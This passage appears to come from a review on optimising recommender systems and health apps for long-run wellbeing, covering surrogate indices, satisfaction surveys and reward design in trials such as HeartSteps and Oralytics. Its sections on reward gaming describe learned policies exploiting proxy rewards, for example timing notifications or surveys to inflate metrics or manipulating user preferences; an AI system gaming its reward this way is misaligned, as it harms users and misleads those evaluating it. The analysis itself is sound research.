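Yang and colleagues estimate that the two policies were worth $4–5 million over three years compared with offering nothing. This total was projected using the index, not observed as revenue, and combines $1.7 million for the first group with $2.8 million for the second. The comparison at 18 months makes the estimate more credible, though the interval is wide enough to include a substantial loss from using the index.

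The target was revenue, so a subscriber who never reads the paper but forgets to cancel counts as a success. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a telecommunications company contacted customers to recommend better plans and more of them left, apparently because the message made them think about what they were paying for. A revenue index would count that message as a mistake, even though it may have helped the customers by interrupting a routine. An index trained on revenue would probably favour leaving such people undisturbed. The same method could serve wellbeing if someone collected long-run data on it.

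### What companies have found

Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe were wary of elaborate indices. They found it hard to do better than the short-run version of the metric they cared about, because early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. For example, a company can predict the effect on daily users in six months from the effect on daily users this week. Participants mostly judged such predictions by whether the early result would have led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is easier to get right than the size of the long-run effect.

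They listed several cases where the short-run version works badly: rare events such as travel bookings, new products, and changes that initially move revenue and engagement in opposite directions. The *Globe*'s discounts are probably another, since early revenue was a poor guide there. For wellbeing, the equivalent of the short-run version would be to ask Dana after a week how she is sleeping. That might work well for many changes but could fail for those that are unpleasant at first, as breaking a habit often is.

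Participants also wanted to be able to explain an index. When it rises in an experiment, managers ask why, and the reason may be hard to find if the model has hundreds of inputs. If the index can be explained, someone can notice that the whole increase came from people opening the app after a notification, and discount it. Participants thought such adjustments were appropriate because the people running an experiment often know how it differs from earlier ones.

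Indices built from ordinary user records have had mixed results. Two organisations reported that such indices led to much the same decisions as the true long-run results. But in a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the sign wrong. A company could also be very confident in a wrong estimate, because the confidence intervals are often much narrower than those for the real outcome and leave out any error from hidden causes such as free time.

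For these reasons, participants preferred to learn an index from past experiments where possible. This requires at least as many long-run experiments as there are early signals in the index, and many companies have too few. The experiments also have to test changes similar to the one being evaluated. An index learned from tests of notifications might be very misleading about a change in ranking, and even an index for notifications can go out of date as the notifications change.

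### Learning from past experiments

An experiment can separate the effect of active days from the effect of free time because it changes active days for a reason unrelated to free time. Suppose the company from the earlier example had once tested badges, which added 0.4 active days and lowered later ratings by 0.2 points, or 0.5 points per added day. If the new feature, like the badges, affects ratings only by adding active days, the company can correctly predict that one extra day will lower ratings by 0.5 points.

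A company with many past experiments can plot each one's effect on active days against its effect on later ratings and fit a line through the points, but differences in people's free time can still distort that line. Random assignment never balances two groups perfectly, so in some experiments the treatment group will have more people with free time by chance. Its active days and later ratings will then both look higher, even if the treatment did nothing. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error. A company can see it by shuffling the treatment and control labels in its old data, which removes any real effects but still leaves the points along a line.

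The error can be large because most experiments hardly change anything. Suppose the true effects on active days have a variance of 0.01 across experiments, while chance differences between groups add a variance of 0.03. An added day truly costs 0.5 points, but chance differences follow the misleading slope of +1 from the past records. The fitted slope is then

(0.01 × −0.5 + 0.03 × 1) ÷ (0.01 + 0.03) ≈ +0.6

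Running more experiments of the same size doesn't help, because each new one brings its own chance differences.

Bibaut and colleagues solve this by splitting each experiment's users into two random halves. In the simplest version, S₁ and S₂ are the estimated effects on active days in the first and second halves, and Y₂ is the estimated effect on later ratings in the second half. The slope is

Σ (S₁ × Y₂) ÷ Σ (S₁ × S₂)

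where the sums run over all the experiments. If the first half of a treatment group happens to have more free time, that says nothing about the second half, so the chance differences average out across experiments. The true effects are the same in both halves and remain. In the example, the slope becomes (0.01 × −0.5) ÷ 0.01 = −0.5, which is correct. With only a few experiments the estimate would be very noisy.

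*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024), later work by some of the same researchers, extends the approach to nonlinear relationships. That could matter for screen time, for example, where the first half hour of an evening may do people good but the third hour may harm them.

### Hidden causes and noisy signals

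A company with no suitable experiments might still be able to correct for a hidden cause if other data reflect it. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, tested this on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young Americans. They randomly split the data from a large trial in two, hid the long-run earnings in one part and hid who had received the training in the other. The random split made the two parts comparable, so differences between them could not explain any failure of the correction.

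In the trial itself, the programme raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by $15.30. A standard index based on earnings and employment in the second and third years predicted a gain of only $7.05. Hung and Chen suggest that unmeasured ability explains the gap. Able people tend to earn more both early and late, so the index predicts low later earnings from low early earnings. But people in training had low early earnings because they were studying instead of working, and the index made the same prediction for them as for people who were struggling.

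Their correction also uses whether each person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language, both of which may be related to ability. Adding these as ordinary background characteristics barely helped, because each is a very rough measure of ability. The new method uses one measure to work out how much of the other reflects ability rather than noise, then removes the part of the relation between early and late earnings that ability explains. This gave an estimate of $16.43.

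This is close to the true figure, but the standard error was $7.92, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about $1 to $32 and includes the standard index's estimate. The method also relies on the debatable assumption that first language affects fourth-year earnings only through ability, the earlier earnings and employment, and the other recorded characteristics. The standard index's failure is more relevant to Dana's app, because Wind-down also involves a sacrifice at the start. If past users who enjoyed their first week tended to do well later, an index would count her boredom against the playlist, even though the boredom is part of how it helps her.

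Lal and colleagues deal with a different problem, which is that a company may have hundreds of early signals and none of them is very good. They assume that the signals are noisy measurements of something the company can't observe, such as satisfaction, and that the whole effect on the long-run outcome passes through it. When an index relies on noisy signals, it underestimates the effect. If satisfaction varies between people with variance σ², and each of k signals adds independent noise with variance τ², an ordinary regression recovers a fraction

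kσ² ÷ (kσ² + τ²)

of the true effect. With noise four times as large as the variation in satisfaction, one signal recovers 20% of the effect, four signals recover 50% and 36 signals recover 90%.

When many signals overlap, ordinary regression can give them very unstable weights. Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. This pulls the estimate further towards zero but makes it more stable. In simulations with several hidden causes, ridge regression improved as they added signals, while the common practice of picking the ten strongest signals got worse, because some signals look strong only by chance.

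Adding signals helps only if they are relevant to the long-term outcome. Fifty counts of clicks, likes and minutes may measure engagement very accurately and still be almost no help in predicting sleep. The method also assumes that no hidden cause, such as free time, affects both the signals and the outcome. If one did, all fifty counts would reflect it, and averaging them would only measure free time more precisely.

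### Changes that stay in place

Changes to a recommender usually stay in place, unlike a job-training course, which ends. Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) show in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* that a surrogate index estimates the wrong effect for such lasting changes. The index is used to predict people's later outcomes from their condition at the end of a short experiment, based on what happened to similar people in the past. Because those earlier people didn't have the new feature, the index estimates the effect of having the feature during the experiment and then losing it.

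In the invented table for Dana, one week of wind-down followed by nine weeks of clickable gives her 14 nights asleep by eleven, compared with 10 if she never has wind-down. Ten weeks of wind-down would give her 57. An index based on her condition after the first week would predict a gain of about 4 nights instead of 47, because in past records a weakened habit soon came back.

Tran and colleagues propose using offline reinforcement learning instead. A short experiment shows how people move from one state to the next with and without the feature. If these patterns stay the same over time, the value function Q can project them as far ahead as the company likes. For Dana, the company would only need to observe how wind-down affects people with strong and weak habits. But the method needs a description of each person that includes everything relevant to what happens next. If the app doesn't record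 how strong her habit is, or if she would grow tired of the playlist after two months, the projection will be wrong.

### Why a good forecast can make a bad reward

When a company uses a surrogate index to judge experiments, it applies the index to changes that people designed, usually for reasons other than raising the index. If it uses the index as a reward instead, it trains a policy to find whatever raises the index most, and the policy will tend to find cases where the index is wrong.

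Selection explains part of this. Suppose a company considers 1,000 changes that all have no effect, and the index misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The index looks accurate on any one change. But the change with the highest score will appear to be worth about 0.32 points, so a system that always picks the highest score will get less benefit than the index predicted every time. The penalties in conservative Q-learning address a similar problem with actions that are rare in the log, but they can't correct an error in the reward itself.

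A policy can also change what the signals mean. One participant in the workshop described how this can happen in an ordinary team. In past experiments, engagement seven days after a change predicted engagement after 60 days. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. The notification would bring more people to the app on day seven, but their visits would no longer show that they liked the change. Sigerson and colleagues call this metric gaming. A trained policy could do the same without anyone intending it. If it controls notifications and the reward counts visits on day seven, it only has to learn that sending notifications on that day increases visits.

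Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predicted purchases well when all the ads in the past records were informative, but a clickbait ad also draws clicks from people who aren't interested in the product. Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time people spend on the seller's website, which would probably reduce the error in predicting purchases. A policy that learned from both signals could then favour ads that also keep people on the website without making them want the product.

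Suppose Dana's app used the earlier index for sleep as its reward, earning 0.3 points for every night she closed it by eleven. It could get her to do that by offering the playlist, or by showing her such dull videos from 10:50 that she switched to a rival app and watched there until one. Both evenings would look the same in the log, and dull videos might work more reliably. The past records contain almost no evenings of the second kind, because no earlier version of the app had any reason to drive people away at 10:50. In those records, closing the app early usually did mean going to sleep.

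*The Boston Globe*'s policy had much less room to go wrong, because it chose only between a discount and nothing in the first experiment, and among seven options in the second, all designed by people. Yang and colleagues also kept some of the choices random so that they could learn from new results. But they describe how an index like theirs could fail. If only devoted subscribers read a certain section, reading it predicts that someone will stay. An action that got less devoted subscribers to read it would raise the index without making them any more likely to stay. A system that chose which articles to promote could raise the index this way every day.

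Refitting the index on newer data would eventually correct such errors, since the new records would include people who read the section only because of the promotion. But when an index predicts a six-month outcome, a mistake takes six months to appear. A policy updated nightly would have changed about 180 times by then, so the corrected index would describe how people responded to versions of the policy that were no longer in use.

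## Asking users: ratings and satisfaction surveys

Asking users can expose a bad proxy much sooner than waiting to correct an index. If Dana's app had asked her about the dull videos at 10:50, she could have complained the same evening. She could also have reported things her behaviour doesn't reveal, for example that a clip was misleading or that she wished she had gone to bed. The main practical difficulty is that very few users answer.

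### From a few answers to a score for every video

Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen during about 0.5% of video views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that users click on fewer than 2% of these questions, so Kuaishou gets at most one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches sixty clips a night would answer about twice a year.

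Companies therefore use the answers they get to train a model that predicts how any user would respond to any item. YouTube was doing this by 2019. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop where five of the seven platforms present said they already used such surveys. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) applies the idea to AI-written summaries in search results.

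Google researchers put the predicted answer into the reward of a recommender that learned from logs by offline reinforcement learning. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, described an early version, and a fuller account followed in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025). The surveys asked people to rate something they had recently watched or read from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as satisfied. Their model estimates the probability p that a user would be satisfied with an item. The reward is then

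engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

The cut-off can change which video ranks first. Suppose Dana would watch a compilation of stunts for 10 minutes with p = 0.7, and a cookery video for 6 minutes with p = 0.9. The compilation ranks first on minutes alone, and still does after multiplying by p, with 7 against 5.4. With the cut-off, it scores 0 and the cookery video ranks first with 5.4. In live tests, multiplying by p without the cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement.

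In a test of more than a month, the version with the cut-off raised satisfying engagement by 0.23% and cut unsatisfying engagement by 0.93%. Both figures come from a second model that also predicts survey answers, so they could share some of the first model's errors. But actual one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, and dislikes, which the researchers had left out of the training, fell by 1.11%. The effects may be small partly because the researchers changed only one of several systems that propose items to a final ranker.

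This reward still grows with the time people spend on an item, and the surveys ask only about items people have consumed. If Dana puts her phone down at 10:55, she has nothing to rate, and the sleep she gains adds nothing to the reward. She could also be satisfied with each of sixty clips and still regret spending the evening watching them.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook now uses survey answers to rank short videos. Facebook asks people in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model learns to predict the answers, and the ranking system modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

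The predictions are often wrong. When Meta's model identifies a video as a good match, the user agrees 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the rules it replaced. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. With that correlation, videos predicted to rate one standard deviation above the mean actually rate only about 0.2 standard deviations above it, on average. Such predictions are accurate enough to improve averages over billions of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to what Dana thinks of a particular clip.

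The errors may also be concentrated among particular people. Meta's model uses the main system's engagement predictions as inputs. If people who watch a video to the end are usually satisfied with it, the model will tend to predict that Dana is satisfied with her late-night clips too. It could learn that she is an exception only from the answers of people like her.

### Who answers

An earlier Google paper, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020), found that the people who answer surveys are not a fair sample of users. It reports that about 2% of users responded, and that response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher.

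To use invented numbers, suppose Dana's app shows 10,000 surveys. After daytime sessions it shows 6,000, gets 180 answers, and 144 of them are "satisfied". After late-night sessions it shows 4,000, gets 40 answers, and 16 are "satisfied". Overall, 73% of the answers are positive. The Google researchers correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by

1 ÷ (probability that this person would answer in this situation)

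A daytime answer then counts for about 33 people and a late-night answer for 100, which lowers the estimate to 64%.

The correction works only if, within each group, the people who answer are like those who don't. Suppose that, late at night, satisfied people are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied people. If only 1,000 of the 4,000 were satisfied, the true overall figure would be 58%, but the app would get the same 40 answers as in the first case.

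In a live test, the weighting reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. It fell most among users who had answered less than 0.84% of their surveys, but rose slightly among those who answered most often.

TikTok uses a similar correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys in which TikTok asks users whether they liked a video and whether it was inappropriate. A model predicts the answers, and the ranking formula adds these predictions, each with its own weight, to the scores for likes, follows and so on. After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

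*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that non-response can also distort a randomised experiment. If a new feed makes unhappy users less willing to answer, its average rating will rise even though nobody is happier.

### What to ask, and when

The choice of question can reverse what the app learns. Here are answers Dana might give about two kinds of evening.

| Question (invented answers, 1 to 5 unless stated) | When the app asks | Sixty clips | Four-video playlist |
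|---|---|---|---|
| How much did you enjoy that? | End of the session | 4 | 2 |
| Was last night's session worth your time? | Next morning | 2 | 4 |
| How much do you wish you had stopped sooner? | Next morning | 5 | 1 |
| How satisfied are you with your life? (0 to 10) | Three months later | 7 | 7 |

An app that learned from answers to the first question would offer the clips, and one that learned from answers to the second would offer the playlist. The question about regret also favours the playlist, but an app could reduce regret to zero by being so dull that nobody opened it. Asking about regret is therefore more useful alongside a question about what people gained. The last question doesn't distinguish between the two evenings.

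Platforms mostly ask users straight away. Kuaishou's question appears once someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, because its designers want to know how people feel during the experience. This timing suits a target such as mood, but it works much less well for Dana's goal of being asleep by eleven, because she feels the effects of missing it the next morning.

Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins. Dana would then have had a night to think about her answer, but the survey would miss anyone who had deleted the app. A broader question also brings back the problem of telling which action caused the result. Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2020) note in *Surveys Without Questions* that companies can't trace an overall rating back to particular interactions.

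*Retentive Relevance* compares three survey questions using nearly 200,000 answers from 18 countries. Without any survey answers, a model could predict with 78% accuracy whether someone would return the next day. Adding people's answers about how likely they were to come back for similar posts raised this to 83%. Adding their answers about whether the video matched their interests or had been worth their time made no significant difference.

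The researchers, who work at Meta, take this as evidence for asking users how likely they are to return, which makes sense if return is the goal. But at 11:50 Dana might answer "very likely" because she knows her own habits, even if she would rather not come back. A question that a company chooses because it predicts retention will share many of retention's faults. The failure of "worth your time" to predict return may even count in its favour, since people often go back to things that weren't worth their time.

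Smaller changes in wording matter too. Participants in the workshop had often found that answers to "Do you like this post?" differed greatly from answers to "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook chose the question to support a decision it had already made about what to demote.

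Mood also affects answers. If Dana rates everything a point lower after a bad day at work, the effect should roughly cancel out across many users, as long as the app chooses at random when to ask. It won't cancel out if the policy controls the timing, because a policy rewarded for high ratings could learn to ask just after the funniest clip, when users are in a better mood.

People can also change how they use a scale. Dana might give the playlist 4 in January and 3 in June because she has become used to sleeping well, even though it still helps her just as much. Subtracting each person's average rating corrects for people who are always generous or always harsh, but not for this drift. A randomly chosen control group helps if its standards drift in the same way, which won't happen if the playlist itself has raised Dana's standards.

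Life satisfaction comes closest to one of the possible targets, but a recommender has little effect on it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that even large changes to ranking typically shift well-being and similar measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. With a 2% response rate, a company would have to send the survey to nearly 8 million people per group to detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had spent six months without it.

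Narrower questions are better at detecting change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, while general well-being didn't measurably change. For Dana's app, a weekly question about sleep would probably be more informative than one about her whole life.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far a feed that learns from engagement departs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also gathered the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions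 about all these posts in random order.

The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt angrier and thought worse of their political opponents after reading the posts the algorithm chose, but they also felt slightly happier.

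The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see posts like each one. The algorithm's choices scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political posts scored 0.18 lower. The difference in use is large by comparison. In a long-running Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's answers. They scored each post 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts out of about twenty. These posts expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's choices, and were less partisan and hostile.

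But the simulated feed was less partisan mainly because it dropped posts from the other side. It also cut hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards opponents about the same. People's views of the two sides were not significantly different after reading it than after reading the algorithm's feed. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile post, hostility towards opponents fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side didn't rise. So a company may need to specify political balance separately, because asking each person what they want won't necessarily produce it.

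The simulation had few posts to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them, so civil posts from the other political side may have been scarce. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and nobody used the new feed day to day. The simulation used people's real answers about every post, but a platform would have to rely on much less accurate predictions.

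### Surveys, quality and retention

Surveys are one of several ways to look beyond engagement. Platforms also use quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait or spam. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps people coming back more than showing them chronologically. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months.

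Within a ranked feed, though, the posts with the highest predicted engagement are often of low quality, especially on politics and health. Giving weight to quality therefore reduces engagement somewhat at first, but workshop participants generally believed that many quality scores raise long-term retention. The Facebook and YouTube reversals described earlier support this belief. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the few kinds of change whose early and late effects are more likely to have opposite signs.

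Survey answers tend to agree with quality scores. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of users' "worth your time" survey answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Another useful sign of quality is whether an item appeals to people who usually disagree. On Facebook, comments that engaged a politically mixed audience were of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

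Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others didn't. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Meta has since reported that the interest survey improved retention on Reels, but gave no figure. Ranking by the question about return raised sessions per user by 0.03% in a 14-day test, but the researchers say this doesn't establish any longer-run value to users.

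Ranking by interest improved retention, even though answers to the same question didn't predict who would return the next day. These findings are compatible because the prediction compares people who gave different answers, while the experiment changes what people see. A video that suits Dana's interests may make her slightly more likely to return, even if her answer adds little to what the company already knows about her routine.

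In the tests at Google and Meta, satisfaction and use rose together, so the companies gave up little by listening to users. But Dana's next-morning answers would lead the app to show her less, and these tests don't show whether a company would keep a survey reward that permanently lowered use.

### Do the answers measure welfare?

The case for surveys is that people usually know more about their own experience than a company can infer from their clicks. If, as Anwar and colleagues assume, people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose, that is another reason to use surveys. Dislikes and reports fell when Google and TikTok used survey answers, which is some evidence that the answers are informative.

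Kuaishou's check on its survey is less persuasive. Li and colleagues show that people who answer "satisfied" about a video also engage with it more than usual. Some agreement is reassuring, but the survey was meant to correct for the faults of engagement, and it would add nothing if the two agreed perfectly.

The main objection to ratings is that people adapt to what they are given. After a year of watching short clips, Dana may give an average clip a 4 because she no longer compares it with a good film or an early night. She may also rationalise the hour and a half she just spent on the app by telling herself it was worth it. Either way, high ratings could reflect the feed's past influence as much as its value.

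The Twitter audit suggests that adaptation is incomplete. Most participants had presumably spent a long time with the algorithm's feed, yet they still rated its political posts lower than those from the alternative feed. They judged the two sets of posts mixed together, so they had little reason to defend either one. But people put a lower price on Facebook after four weeks away, which suggests that they had adapted to some extent.

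How much adaptation matters depends on the target outcome. Dana's rating is accurate if the target is experienced mood and she really does enjoy her evenings more after lowering her standards. But if the target is her goal of sleeping by eleven, her contentment with the clips is irrelevant.

Adaptation becomes more worrying when a policy can plan for it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that most recommenders look only at the immediate response, and suggests that reinforcement learning with suitable measures could plan sequences of recommendations for people's well-being. But the same foresight would let a policy find ways to make people easier to please. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a simulated film service in which recommendations themselves raise or lower a user's satisfaction, and warns that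 such systems could learn to influence what people want. (A later section takes up this problem, and another covers chatbots that learn from thumbs-up ratings.)

A company could test for adaptation by randomly assigning people to different feeds for two months and then asking everyone to rate the same set of videos. If people who had the clickable feed rated those videos differently, the feed would have changed their tastes or their use of the scale. The company could then swap the feeds for another two months and ask people which period they would choose to repeat. Dana would be comparing two kinds of evening she had experienced, which she can't do when the app asks her about a single clip.

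## Stated goals: learning to help people do what they said they wanted

Dana rates an evening after the app has influenced it. If she says on Sunday afternoon that she wants to be asleep by eleven that week, she sets the standard in advance, when the next clip isn't tempting her. The app still has to turn her goal into a number it can calculate every night. Health apps offer the best evidence on how to do this, because they record the behaviour people are trying to change. A step counter logs walking and a toothbrush with sensors logs brushing, while a video app mostly logs what people watch.

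### From a goal to a number

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks at suitable moments. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) gives the app's long-range objective as better heart health, achieved by helping people with heart disease reach and maintain recommended levels of activity. That outcome takes years to observe, which is too long to guide each decision about whether to send a suggestion, so the app's designers chose a near-term outcome, the number of steps someone takes in the next 30 minutes.

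Improving the near-term outcome doesn't guarantee a better long-term one. If someone walks at three o'clock instead of after dinner, the 30-minute step count goes up but the day's total stays the same. Counting steps over 24 hours would reveal this, but it wouldn't show whether the person will still be walking next year.

Near-term outcomes also make prompts look better than they are. A suggestion to walk rarely makes anyone walk less in the next half hour, so an algorithm that looks no further will tend to send one at every opportunity. People then stop reading them or remove the app, which Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe as a constant risk for systems that learn by trying things on people. Designers therefore subtract a cost:

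reward = near-term progress − cost of burden

Dana's near-term progress score might be 1 for a night when Dana is asleep by eleven and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for each reminder after the first.

### A burden term for toothbrushing

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. An electric toothbrush records each session, and twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, the app decides whether to send an encouraging message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, measure the quality of a session by

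Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P is the number spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds. The cap of 180 means that the algorithm gains nothing by getting people to brush for longer and longer.

The algorithm learns from Q − C, where C is the burden. If the app sends no message, C is 0. If it sends one, C is the sum of two possible charges:

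- ξ₁, if the person has recently brushed well (a weighted average of Q above 111) and the app has recently sent messages more than about half the time
- ξ₂, if the app has recently sent messages more than about 80% of the time, however well the person brushes

Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. Suppose, for illustration, that each penalty is 10 points and a message adds 6 seconds of good brushing. If someone averages 90 seconds and has received messages 60% of the time, sending another incurs no penalty, so the app gains 6 points. If someone averages 130 seconds and has received just as many messages, sending another incurs a 10-point penalty, so the app does better not to send one.

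The term for next week's value in the earlier rule for Q-values would account for such delayed effects. But Oralytics makes only 140 decisions per person, and brushing varies a lot for other reasons, so Trella and colleagues didn't expect to have enough data to learn that term. They used a contextual bandit, a simpler method that considers only the immediate reward in the current situation, and used C to represent later effects. They still judge the algorithm by total brushing quality, without the deduction, which they include in the reward to help improve that total.

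The weak point is that nobody had data on when messages become annoying. The team's earlier brushing records came from groups of 32 and 13 people, none of whom had received messages. This is another case of the coverage problem, and the designers guessed how much messaging people would tolerate. Experts chose the thresholds, and the team tuned the penalties on simulated users.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the Oralytics app. The app updated its policy every Sunday using data from all participants, who came from dental clinics in Los Angeles. The algorithm made the decisions for everyone in the trial. The team planned to start a randomised controlled trial in spring 2025 to test whether people brush better with Oralytics than without it.

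### What walking suggestions achieved

The HeartSteps team had better data on burden because its first trial randomised whether to send each suggestion. Five times a day for six weeks, each of 37 sedentary adults had a 30% chance of receiving one. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, lets researchers compare the same person's next half hour with and without a suggestion.

According to *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, a walking suggestion at the start of the study more than doubled the steps taken in the next half hour, adding 271. Over the whole study, a walking suggestion added an average of only 59 steps, or 24%. Suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect. Five walking suggestions a day would add about 300 steps, even if each kept adding 59 and none of those steps replaced a later walk.

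Because the effect of the suggestions fades, a policy learned from the first week of such a log would greatly overestimate their effect in the sixth.

For the second version, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, kept a running total of recent suggestions for each person, which they call dosage. At each of the five daily decision times,

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision

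If someone receives a suggestion every time, their dosage rises towards 20, and a week without suggestions then lowers it to about 3. In the first trial, a higher dosage was associated with smaller effects and fewer steps later on. The algorithm therefore estimates how many future steps will be lost if it sends a suggestion now, given the person's current dosage. It sends one with a probability equal to the estimated chance that the immediate gain exceeds this loss, within limits that keep the probability from reaching 0 or 1. It updates its estimates every night from the day's data.

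If sensors suggest that the person is driving, the app sends nothing. That rule doesn't depend on the reward at all.

The team has since decided to change the near-term outcome. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, cite evidence that how people feel about physical activity is a better predictor of whether they keep it up than short bursts of activity are. The next version will therefore use those feelings as its near-term outcome and pair walking suggestions with something pleasant. A suggestion that leads to an unpleasant walk in the rain would score well on steps but perhaps badly on the new measure. Feelings are harder to record than steps, so the change brings back some of the problems of surveys.

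### A trial with thousands of people

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test of messages chosen by reinforcement learning. The PEARL trial randomly assigned 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group received no trial messages, and the other three received one message a day, in the morning or the afternoon, from the same library of about 155 messages.

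One of these groups received messages with random themes at random times. For another, a fixed rule chose the theme and time based on people's answers to an initial survey. Someone who reported trouble with planning got more messages about planning, and 70% of messages arrived at the person's preferred time of day. For the third, an algorithm learned which messages led to the largest increase in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's own baseline.

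| Extra steps a day with learned messages, compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not statistically significant) |
| Messages chosen from survey answers | 238 | 135 (not statistically significant) |

People walked about 5,600 steps a day beforehand, so the second-month gain over sending no messages was about 4%. Lee and colleagues argue that 200 to 300 extra steps could matter across a large population if they last.

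The evidence is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The researchers had chosen four comparisons for the second month as their main test, and none showed a significant difference. The comparison between learned messages and no messages wasn't among them. They registered the trial only afterwards, and they analysed only the 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and had enough step data, which leaves out many who lost interest. The learned messages probably did some good, but it's much less clear that they still worked better than randomly chosen ones after the first month.

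The survey-based messages did no better than random ones in either month. This weakens the case for an app simply doing what people tell it, since users had told it what was holding them back and when they wanted messages. Lee and colleagues suggest that a one-time survey can't capture obstacles that change from day to day. The fixed survey-based rule also sent many messages about physical opportunity, the theme that users gave the fewest thumbs-ups.

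People can be right that they want to walk more and still misjudge which message will help them do it on a given day. Dana might say that she needs a stern reminder at 10:45 but respond better to a playlist at 10:15. An app could use the goal she stated and learn from the log how to help her reach it.

### Preparing to quit smoking

Quitting smoking is closer to Dana's problem than walking is, because it means giving up a habit. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022), in *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, built a chat-based coach for daily smokers who were considering or preparing to quit. In each of five sessions, the coach assigned a small task, such as listing and ranking their reasons for quitting. It also chose how to encourage the person. It could cite experts, appeal to what similar people think, remind the smoker of their decision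 to quit, help them make a specific plan, or add no persuasion.

At the next session, the smoker rated the effort they had put in from 0 to 10. The coach's reward ranged from −1 to 1, with 0 for average effort. If the average was 5.5, an effort of 8 gave a reward of 0.56 and an effort of 3 gave −0.45.

For the first two sessions, the coach chose its approach at random. The researchers then trained four policies on the resulting data from 516 people and didn't update them afterwards. The first always used the approach with the best average result. The second also considered the smoker's current state, such as whether they thought they could do the task. The third also counted future rewards, with a discount factor of 0.85, because one message can make a later one more effective. The fourth gave extra weight to data from people with similar personalities and a similar readiness to exercise.

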